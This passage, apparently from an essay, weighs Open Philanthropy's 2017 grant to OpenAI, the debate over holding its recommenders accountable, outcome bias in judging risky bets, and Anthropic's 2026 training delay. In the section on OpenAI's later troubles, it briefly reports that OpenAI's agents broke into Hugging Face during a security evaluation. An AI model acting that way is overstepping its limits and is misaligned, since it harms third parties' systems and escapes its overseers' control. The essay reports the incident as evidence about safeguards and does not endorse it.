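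He also thinks that some people who claimed to care about safety and to want slower progress "were not really thinking that way". He named nobody, so this isn't an admission that he misjudged OpenAI's leaders. His silence about OpenAI is also weak evidence, because he works for a competitor in which his family owns a large stake.

### Fowler's argument and the reply

In 2024, *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* argued that everyone involved in recommending the grant "shouldn't be allowed anywhere near" AI safety decisions again. Fowler reasoned that OpenAI was clearly putting progress ahead of safety, that this was the default outcome, and that decision-makers have nothing at stake if terrible decisions have no repercussions. He considered the outcome the default because people and companies rarely turn down huge profits and power. A funder should expect a promise to fail when nobody can enforce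 it and such rewards are available later.

Buck Shlegeris replied that the grant's purpose was the partnership, so showing that OpenAI had turned out badly wasn't enough to condemn the people involved. He said Fowler had to show that the grant was obviously bad given what was known at the time. Fowler agreed that this was his claim. He said the grant had produced little influence over governance, helped OpenAI look safe, encouraged people to work there and given money directly to an organisation trying to build human-level AI. He estimated that the same money could have funded an organisation the size of Yudkowsky's institute for about a decade.

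Shlegeris wasn't persuaded. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, prediction markets gave him a substantial chance of staying out. Shlegeris argued that if Altman had stayed out, Fowler wouldn't have called the grant's influence on governance underwhelming. Fowler answered that Open Philanthropy knew much more about OpenAI than an ordinary bettor did. That doesn't help Fowler much, since Open Philanthropy couldn't have known in 2017 how employees and investors would react to a dismissal six years later.

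Shlegeris has a stake in Open Philanthropy's reputation. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, the safety organisation where Shlegeris works, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. But his argument doesn't rely on private knowledge, so readers can check it.

Fowler's second premise also makes the outcome weaker evidence of incompetence. If OpenAI was very likely to put profit first whoever funded it, a competent funder would probably have failed too. Fowler therefore has to show that the small chance of success wasn't worth $30 million. One person in the discussion accepted most of his premises but rejected his conclusion, because something can be hard to influence and still worth trying to influence. That person thought the grant had probably done net harm but had been a great bet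 given what was known at the time.

### Was the outcome bad?

People's opinions of the grant have changed with the news about OpenAI. In 2023, before the board dismissed Altman, one commenter called it quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had ever made. Another thought it had paid off because OpenAI had just promised 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years. A third pointed out that the promise covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's total grew 4.2-fold a year, as the computing power used in training had, that amount would be less than 0.1% of the total by 2027. A year later, Fowler called the grant a terrible decision, although the reasons for making it in 2017 had not changed.

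The loss of influence was a bad outcome by Open Philanthropy's own standard. Karnofsky left the board because his wife was helping to launch Anthropic, a competitor, so one of the ties disclosed in 2017 eventually led to his departure. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, gave up her seat after the attempt to remove Altman. One commenter thought the real mistake was failing to protect the seat, which had become one of the AI safety community's most valuable assets.

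It is harder to say whether OpenAI itself turned out badly. The company is valued at $852 billion (PBS News, 2026) and is racing to build more powerful systems. But the nonprofit still controls the company and has promised $25 billion for health and for helping society cope with AI. People who think a less safety-conscious company would otherwise have taken OpenAI's place can still think the world was lucky to get OpenAI.

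### What would have happened without the grant

Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was equal to about a third of OpenAI's spending in 2017 and a fifth in 2018. OpenAI's cloud computing bill for 2017 was $7.9 million, a quarter of its expenses, so its total expenses were about $32 million. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) puts the nonprofit's expenses for 2018 at $51 million. Many people assumed the grant was a smaller share of the budget. In 2017 some of them concluded that it was only 3%, because they compared the full $30 million with the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, which was far more than OpenAI was spending.

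OpenAI also needed the money. Its lawyer said in a 2026 trial that Elon Musk had stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million during an argument over the organisation's future (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The grant could have replaced half of those donations.

Without the grant, OpenAI might still have raised the money elsewhere. Someone who had reread messages from 2016 and discussed them with Karnofsky thought OpenAI would most likely have created its for-profit company and sought investors somewhat sooner, though its other donors might have given more instead. This person saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would never have started, and hoped the grant had even slowed AI down. They also said that Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join the board and would not have minded a refusal, so OpenAI did not offer the seat out of a desperate need for cash.

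A sceptic replied that research is unpredictable and money buys more attempts. He compared it to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance each time of a model impressive enough to transform the organisation's prospects. If OpenAI had $100 million from other sources, its chance of at least one such model would be 63%. The grant's $30 million would raise that to 73%. If OpenAI already had $1 billion, success would be almost certain and the grant would make practically no difference. The grant's effect therefore depends on how much of the pledged money OpenAI could have used.

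Suppose OpenAI had an 80% chance of ending up roughly where it is without the grant, and an 82% chance with it. If the grant could only push OpenAI in that direction, there is about a 2.4% chance (2 in 82) that OpenAI would have ended up somewhere else without it. Suppose instead that Karnofsky's influence lowered the chance to 78%. The result we see would have been almost as likely, so where OpenAI is today hardly helps us tell a harmful grant from a helpful one.

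A two-percentage-point increase in the chance of a catastrophe would still be an enormous harm. But anyone judging the grant would have to estimate that increase from how the grant worked, because they can't infer it from what became of OpenAI.

The grant may have had its largest effect through recruitment. If it persuaded a few talented researchers that joining OpenAI was a good way to reduce risk, that could matter more than the $30 million. One commenter guessed that people from effective altruism who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and thought the money had mattered very little by comparison. He said his guess was higher than most people's, and he didn't think the grant was responsible for most of those people being there.

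Karnofsky's work on the board could have outweighed all of this, but outsiders can't observe it because board meetings are private. One person recalls Ajeya Cotra saying that the seat had led to positive changes she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement. This account is second-hand, and Cotra worked for the funder. Her remark is slight evidence that the changes were real, but outsiders can't tell how large they were or whether OpenAI would have made them anyway.

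Open Philanthropy can better answer this. In 2017 it planned yearly reviews and a fuller one after three years, to assess whether the partnership had led to concrete changes at OpenAI and whether the two organisations still agreed about the risks. Its findings from 2018 to 2020 would be much better evidence about the grant than anything OpenAI did in 2026.

### Who objected, and when

If the grant was obviously going to fail, somebody should have said so beforehand. Hoffman (2017) criticised it within weeks in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that if $30 million was trivial to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else for the seat, which was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He worried that people deciding where to put their resources a year later would take the grant as a sign that OpenAI was good for safety. If the money did matter to OpenAI, he argued,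 then Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation he thought was increasing the risk.

Some readers replied that OpenAI was already famous and didn't need the endorsement, or that it might not have received the billion dollars it was pledged. Hoffman's argument holds up well, since the later complaints about recruitment are close to what he feared, and the spending figures make his point about money stronger than it first seemed. But he didn't predict that investors would overpower a nonprofit board, so he deserves credit for seeing a downside of the grant, and much less for foreseeing what happened to OpenAI.

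Another critic says he has publicly opposed the inside strategy since 2018, predicting that it would fail because of the companies' incentives and would create harmful conflicts of interest. He says he could find the old comments, and that almost anyone he has dealt with at the laboratories would confirm his account. He identified the mechanism that Fowler blames, so his prediction is more specific than Hoffman's. A judge would still want to read the comments to see how precise they were. His warnings also began a year after the grant, so they don't show that Open Philanthropy ignored him in 2017, but they do count against people who kept recommending jobs at OpenAI after hearing them.

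Evidence from the 2026 trial suggests that people inside OpenAI saw the pressure early. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that the founders decided nearly a decade earlier that they needed a for-profit company to attract talent and raise large sums. The Philadelphia Inquirer likewise reports that OpenAI's need for more money had become clear by 2017. It isn't public whether Karnofsky knew this when he recommended the grant. He was on the board when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and by then he must have known. His response would show more about his judgment than the grant does, because he had better information and a vote.

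### The prediction that failed

Years before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy correctly predicted that OpenAI and DeepMind would matter, when many well-informed people would have called that speculative. Anyone who holds the grant against Karnofsky should also give him credit for this prediction, although his advisers at OpenAI had an obvious reason to rate their employer highly.

The claim that OpenAI's leaders shared Open Philanthropy's values has held up much worse. Two people can sincerely agree about a distant risk and then disagree once one of them runs a company that needs billions of dollars. Open Philanthropy expected some disagreement, but it seems to have pictured productive discussions between partners. Its published case doesn't cover how much a board seat would matter if OpenAI came to depend on investors, or how Open Philanthropy would keep its influence after the three-year grant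 ended.

The published case also doesn't describe how the grant could do harm, such as that the money might speed up AI or that the partnership might work as an endorsement. This is a fault by Open Philanthropy's own standard, since it had told its staff to look harder for counterarguments when a project could do more damage. The full file may have covered these dangers. Open Philanthropy said that explaining all its thinking about the grant's size would be too difficult, and Karnofsky said in 2023 that it tries very hard to understand the downsides of its big decisions. If the file did cover them, releasing that part would answer much of the criticism.

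### Whether OpenAI's later troubles add evidence

OpenAI has given its critics much more to cite since Fowler wrote. In October 2025 it finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), the nonprofit received a 26% stake, now worth about $130 billion. Musk claimed in court that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission, but KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims. The verdict doesn't show whether OpenAI became more or less careful about safety.

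In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Redwood Research investigated the attack, according to Stan, and METR published findings about it in August. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California was suing OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Counting each of these as another failure by the people who funded OpenAI can overstate the evidence against them. Suppose OpenAI was 1.5 times as likely to become a commercial company racing its rivals if its 2017 funders were careless as if they were careful. As with one failed bet, that outcome would lower a judge's confidence that they were careful from 70% to 61%. If she also counts the restructuring, the break-in and the lawsuit as independent failures with the same ratio, the combined ratio is 1.5⁴, or about 5, and her confidence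 falls to 32%.

That second figure is wrong because the first event led to the later ones. A company that needs vast capital will want a structure that investors like, and a company racing its rivals may run powerful agents with too few safeguards. Once OpenAI needed that capital and was racing its rivals, these events were about as likely whether its early funders had been careful or careless. The ratio for each is therefore close to 1, and the judge should stay near 61%. The lawsuit adds even less because it consists of allegations about the break-in, which she has already counted.

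The later events do bear on how bad the outcome was. The break-in is evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were poor in 2026, so it weakens any claim that Karnofsky's years on the board left the company with lasting habits of caution. The break-in could also matter more to a judge if it revealed old information, such as a 2018 memo in which a director dismissed a warning about this kind of accident. She would then learn what the decision-makers knew, which she can't learn from another bad headline about OpenAI.

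### The decision, the people and the companies' incentives

Fowler hasn't shown that the grant was plainly bad given what was known in 2017, and he agreed that he hadn't made the full case. Paying $30 million for a voice in what became one of the most important companies in the world could have been a good bet even if it was likely to fail. The best criticism is that Open Philanthropy apparently gave too little weight to what would happen if the bet went wrong. Anyone who read the published reasons in 2017 could have made that criticism, and it would stand even if Altman had never returned to OpenAI.

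The case is weaker evidence about the people involved, and its strength varies from person to person. Karnofsky led the organisation, took the board seat and had the closest personal ties, while Christiano was one of several advisers. Karnofsky now thinks that even good work on AI has close to a 50% chance of doing net harm. If he is right, a harmful result is only slight evidence that a funder was careless, but the original case for spending $30 million also looks weaker.

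Karnofsky's use of his access is more informative. In 2022, after he had left the board, someone asked him about nondisparagement agreements at OpenAI, which stop former employees from criticising the company. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI used them and that he hadn't signed one. Wei Dai, a commenter on Fowler's post, argues that he could have asked his contacts there. This was a small lapse at most, but it was his own choice, and the result didn't depend on an investor or employee revolt.

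The case is strongest as evidence about how companies respond to incentives. Funders who believed that a nonprofit structure and a few sympathetic directors could restrain a company with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake should believe it much less now. OpenAI kept the structure, at least formally, but the directors lost their seats when they used their power against the chief executive. Although one company can't show that such arrangements always fail, this case shows that a board seat may give directors the least power when they most need it, and anyone relying on a similar arrangement should plan for that. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, a trust that can appoint some of its directors, which Karnofsky describes as an experiment and not a guarantee.

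People still make this kind of bet, but on more modest assumptions. In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit to help oversee safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He says that joining doesn't mean he endorses OpenAI's safety practices, and he asks people to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". In 2017, Open Philanthropy relied on OpenAI's leaders sharing its values. Christiano joined because he thinks he could help reduce the risk if OpenAI rises to the occasion, but he doesn't assume that it will.

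## What should follow for the people who made the bet

In response to a bad outcome, a donor, a board or a prospective employee can correct their beliefs, including how competent they think the decision-maker is. They can also choose someone else to make the next decision, or punish the person who made this one. Punishing a person requires much stronger evidence than not choosing them again. When Fowler wrote in 2024 that nobody behind the OpenAI grant should be allowed near AI safety decisions again, some readers took this as a proposal about who should decide next, and others as a call for punishment.

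### How much evidence each use needs

Even weak evidence is enough to justify changing a belief. If a failure is 1.1 times as likely when the decision-maker is incompetent as when she is competent, a judge should think slightly less of her. If later evidence points the other way, the judge can change her mind again without loss to anyone.

Whether to keep a decision-maker after a failure depends on who else is available. In the earlier example, one failure lowered a judge's confidence that the decision-maker was competent from 70% to 61%. Suppose half the people in the pool of possible replacements are competent. The judge should keep the decision-maker, who can expect to fail in about 48% of future bets, compared with 50% for a newcomer. A second failure in a row lowers her confidence to 51%, still slightly above the 50% for a newcomer. The newcomer becomes the better choice only after a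 third failure, which lowers her confidence to 41%.

After a single failure, the decision-maker is less likely to be competent than an available replacement with a 65% chance of being competent. But the replacement's expected failure rate would be less than one percentage point lower, and the harm from the handover could easily outweigh that gain if grantees lose someone who knows their work.

Anyone judging the leaders therefore needs an actual alternative in mind. Fowler first wanted "objective third parties" to re-examine the leaders' other decisions. One commenter asked who these would be and suggested looking for people who had predicted the problem at the time, which Fowler agreed was better. Another pointed out that if nobody had predicted it, the community had no obvious person to hand power to.

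The judge can also take away a person's authority over one kind of decision and leave the rest. A participant in the same discussion observed that someone can be excellent at research and bad at negotiating with venture capitalists. If the judge concluded from the OpenAI case that Karnofsky was poor at holding a company to its promises, she would have a reason to send someone else to negotiate the next board seat, but little reason to ignore his opinion of a research proposal.

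Punishment needs the strongest evidence because it deliberately harms someone. If the chance that the decision-maker was competent is 61%, punishing everyone in that position would mean punishing about six competent people for every four incompetent ones. Even if someone was certainly incompetent, punishment might not be justified, since people can lack a skill without having done anything wrong. Punishment makes more sense for things a person chose to do, such as hiding a conflict of interest or misleading a donor. A judge can usually establish those without knowing how the bet turned out.

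### The argument over who should go

The pseudonymous commenter sapphire, in *All of sapphire's Comments + Replies*, wrote that everyone who had promoted working with AI companies should retire, willingly or not. sapphire saw no need to blame them, because they had their reasons, "but they chose wrong and should not continue to be leaders." This proposal is about who should lead, but it treats one wrong choice as sufficient grounds for removal and doesn't address whether the successors would have chosen better. Wei Dai thought the grant reflected badly on those involved, though less on Christiano, who was only a technical adviser, but he also thought a permanent ban might go too far.

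Another commenter asked whether forcing leaders out after bad results would deter them from good bets that will probably fail. It could deter even a leader who doesn't care about her job for its own sake. Suppose her remaining years in the post are worth 100 units of good, and a successor's would be worth 70. She can give up 30 units to make a bet with a 10% chance of producing 500, for an average gain of 20. If she has to leave when the bet fails, she also has a 90% chance of losing the 30 units by which she is better than her successor, an average loss of 27. That loss is larger than the gain, so she should turn down a bet that would otherwise be worth making. But this argument assumes that she is better than her successor, and leaders probably overestimate how often that is true.

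One defender of the demand for resignations said it wasn't meant to discourage good risks. The defender argued that working with AI companies had been an obviously doomed strategy, that many people had gone along with it because they trusted their leaders to have good reasons they couldn't share, and that the community was now learning how bad those leaders' decisions had been.

Joe Collman replied that even this kind of learning can discourage good bets, because the people judging decisions see only some of the bets. A funder who does nothing is also making a bet, and if a project that could have mattered enormously never starts, nobody notices. A leader who wants to look competent will therefore make safe, visible bets and pass up risky ones with a higher expected value. Collman, who said he was far from fully informed, thought Open Philanthropy had lately erred by making too few uncertain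 bets rather than too many bad ones.

He suggested separating funders who waste money in ways they can't easily justify from funders who back something that was clearly likely to do great harm. He wanted anyone who punished the second group to make it very clear that the first was safe. That fits the earlier calculation, in which one harmful failure was as strong evidence as 30 harmless ones. The distinction doesn't solve his problem with inaction, though. A list of rejected applications would reveal some missed opportunities, but not the projects that people never proposed because they assumed the funder would say no.

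Fowler argued for repercussions on the grounds that decision-makers otherwise have nothing at stake. A sceptic answered that many of them already believe AI could kill them, and that hardly anyone making a grant worries that a whole field will band together to exclude them seven years later. Ben Pace replied that people worry about their future reputations all the time. Fear of death or of a bad reputation does little to correct someone who sincerely believes a bad bet is a good one. Repercussions are more likely to improve what a person can deliberately control, such as whether she asks for a second opinion.

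### How the leaders treated their critics

One commenter thought a leader whose decision had gone badly should be judged mainly on how she had dealt with opposing views. If she had called the decision difficult and acknowledged the case against it, she could stay, unless someone better was available. But being wrong was unacceptable if she had made her opponents look stupid or used her influence to keep people from hearing them.

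Luck doesn't affect this test, and a judge can apply it on the day of the decision. But the commenter also thought that if the opposition had been too quiet to need suppressing, the mistake wasn't only the leader's, because the problem hadn't been obvious to those around her either. People also stay quiet about problems they do see. One participant said that as a newcomer they wouldn't have pressed an objection, because respected members of the community seemed likely to have subtle reasons of their own. Grantees have a stronger motive to stay quiet, since criticising the field's largest funder could cost them their income. A judge should therefore also ask whether the leader sought objections.

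Ebenezer Dukakis objected that calling for repercussions before anyone had investigated was scapegoating. An investigation works best when the people involved cooperate, which they are less likely to do if they expect punishment. Dukakis cited Google, whose engineers write reviews of serious failures to find the causes without accusing anybody. Google's handbook traces the practice to healthcare and avionics, and warns that people who fear blame will hide problems. Google says the practice has made its services fail less often. Consistent with that warning, agents in Brownback and Kuhn's game who could control what their potential punisher saw used that control to keep their punishments down.

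Dukakis also argued that someone who has made a large mistake has probably learned from it, and that if a difficult field removes its leaders after every mistake, its leaders will always be inexperienced.

The reply was that blameless reviews suit an organisation whose head is investigating her own staff, because she can order the review, question everyone and act on what she finds, whereas it is unclear whom Karnofsky and Christiano answer to. Dukakis agreed that this changed things, and would have had more sympathy for a demand for an investigation or an apology. A foundation's donor could order a review, but may have approved the bet. Even a willing donor may not learn everything, because former employees of AI companies may have signed agreements not to talk. If nobody has the authority to demand answers, a promise not to blame anyone may mean that nobody has to explain what happened.

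### Rewards that favour the worse choice

The economist Moritz Loewenfeld tested whether judging by results can reward bad decisions. In the experiment, which Loewenfeld describes in a talk abstract, agents chose between two lotteries on behalf of principals. One lottery was clearly better, but it usually paid less than the other. Each principal saw the agent's choice and how things turned out, then decided whether to award a bonus.

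Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, sets out a follow-up experiment with several such pairs. In this one, the three states are equally likely:

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | £19.98 | £10.76 | £1.54 | £10.76 |
| Worse | £1.09 | £19.53 | £10.31 | £10.31 |

The better lottery's highest, middle and lowest payoffs are each 45 pence above the worse lottery's, so anyone who likes money should prefer it. But the worse lottery pays more in two of the three states. If a principal rewards only choices that turned out better than the alternative, an agent who picks the worse lottery has a two in three chance of a bonus, twice the chance of an agent who picks the better one.

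Even a small bias can have this effect. In Loewenfeld's model, λ is the weight a principal gives to the outcome, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). She rewards an agent for choosing the better lottery if

λ × (difference in actual payoffs) + (1 − λ) × (difference in average payoffs) ≥ 0

where each difference is the better lottery's figure minus the worse one's. This version assumes that she values every pound equally. In states 2 and 3, the better lottery pays £8.77 less, while its average is only £0.45 higher. She therefore withholds the bonus in both states once λ is above about 0.05. A principal who gives the outcome a weight of just 5% makes the same bonus decisions here as one who considers nothing else.

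In the experiment, principals preferred the better lottery for themselves but were more likely to reward agents for choosing the worse one. The agents expected this, yet most still chose the better lottery. Loewenfeld thinks they failed to reason strategically, and the agents who did reason that way were more likely to choose the worse lottery when they expected to gain from it. Some of the others may have wanted to do what was best for the principal. In the follow-up, he planned to ask agents about their motives and let them revise their choices after seeing a summary of their beliefs.

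Nearly every principal either ignored the outcome or judged almost entirely by it. Those who relied on it more scored lower on a test of whether people check their first intuitive answer. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so the experiment is better evidence that perverse rewards occur than of how much damage they do.

A grant with a 10% chance of an enormous success resembles the better lottery. If a board compares it with a safe grant and praises whichever did better, it will praise the safe grant about nine times in ten. Experienced grantmakers, who know what their board rewards, may be the quickest to stop proposing risky grants. Unlike Loewenfeld's principals, a board can rarely tell which choice was better when it was made, so it has some legitimate reason to consider the result.

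### What to write down beforehand

If a decision-maker records a decision when she makes it, a board depends less on the outcome to judge it. Baron and Hershey argued for penalising bad results partly because it is hard to establish what someone knew, and a good record makes that easier.

The record should include probabilities for specific events by specific dates. A funder seeking influence over an AI company might write that she has a 30% chance of being able to name, within three years, two safety decisions the company changed because of her. If she can't name two, anyone judging her decision will know she gave that outcome a 70% chance and won't have to guess how likely failure seemed to her.

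The decision-maker's reasons matter too, because they show which belief to correct if the bet fails and limit the credit she gets if it succeeds for an unrelated reason. She should list the alternatives she rejected, including doing nothing, so that a later judge can see some of the missed opportunities that worried Collman.

If colleagues disagreed, the record should include their names, their objections and the decision-maker's answers. Reviewers can then see how she treated her critics, and the organisation can more easily find a successor who saw the problem coming. The objectors should give probabilities too, because someone who opposes every grant will have opposed every failure, and a reviewer who checks only the failures will overrate that person's judgment.

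Finally, she should say what would convince her that the bet was wrong, and who will check. Open Philanthropy came close to this in 2017, when it said that renewing the OpenAI grant would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing the risks of AI, or whether the partnership was helping it become one. Those were good questions, but two people looking at the same company could answer them differently. A more useful condition would have named an event, such as OpenAI taking money from investors, and committed Open Philanthropy to reconsidering the partnership within a few months. Someone later asked publicly whether Open Philanthropy had published its planned review, and nobody produced one.

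A foundation that uses these records to punish people will soon get vague ones. It could promise not to hold an honest record against its author if the bet fails, and penalize only people who leave out what they knew or change the record afterwards.

### Anthropic's delay

A recent decision by Anthropic shows what outsiders can assess before they know the outcome. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that Anthropic can improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

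He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is paused. Both assessments can be right, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead over competitors and still give everyone else very little extra time.

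Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They contrast Amodei's proposals with his September essay, in which he hoped to gain "an extra year or two". Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as first steps. A judge who accepts the model can conclude before the outcome is known that these measures fall far short of what he wanted.

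Many outcomes will add little evidence. Suppose the chance of a serious incident with the next model is 3% if the extra security and alignment work achieves nothing, and 2% if it helps. If there is no incident, the odds that the work helped barely change, because the chance of no incident was 98% if it helped and 97% if it didn't. An incident would favour the view that the work achieved nothing by only 1.5 to 1. It also wouldn't show that Anthropic was wrong to wait, since six weeks might have been too short.

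Nobody will be able to confirm Lifland's estimate by seeing when dangerous capabilities arrive, either, because nobody can predict to within a few days when they would have arrived without the delay. People will have to judge the estimate by the model's assumptions. If a competitor overtakes Anthropic in the spring, that might have happened anyway in such a close race. If competitors announce delays of their own, that would lend some support to Amodei's theory that other companies copy responsible practices, but growing public pressure to slow down could also explain it.

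Amodei (2026) already counts past results in Anthropic's favour, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that its "track record validates the overall strategy" and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. The sacrifices are evidence that its leaders will accept losses for caution, but they can't show whether the strategy has made AI safer, because that depends on what other companies would have done if Anthropic didn't exist.

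Anthropic's decision in January could be more informative. WSOC-TV reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Suppose a company that takes this standard seriously would need to extend the delay 40% of the time, while one that doesn't would extend it only 5% of the time. An extension would then be eight times as likely from the serious company, while starting on schedule would be only about 1.6 times as likely from the other.

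The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. The post says Anthropic disclosed a delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so it accepts that the company probably did postpone something. But outsiders can't learn from a prospectus whether the work met its goals.

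Anthropic could fix much of this before January. Amodei says it has begun working with outside evaluators who are supposed to have roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic could give them the original schedule, the tests that the security and alignment work has to pass, and any objections from staff. The evaluators could then report whether Anthropic kept to its conditions, even if the details had to stay confidential.
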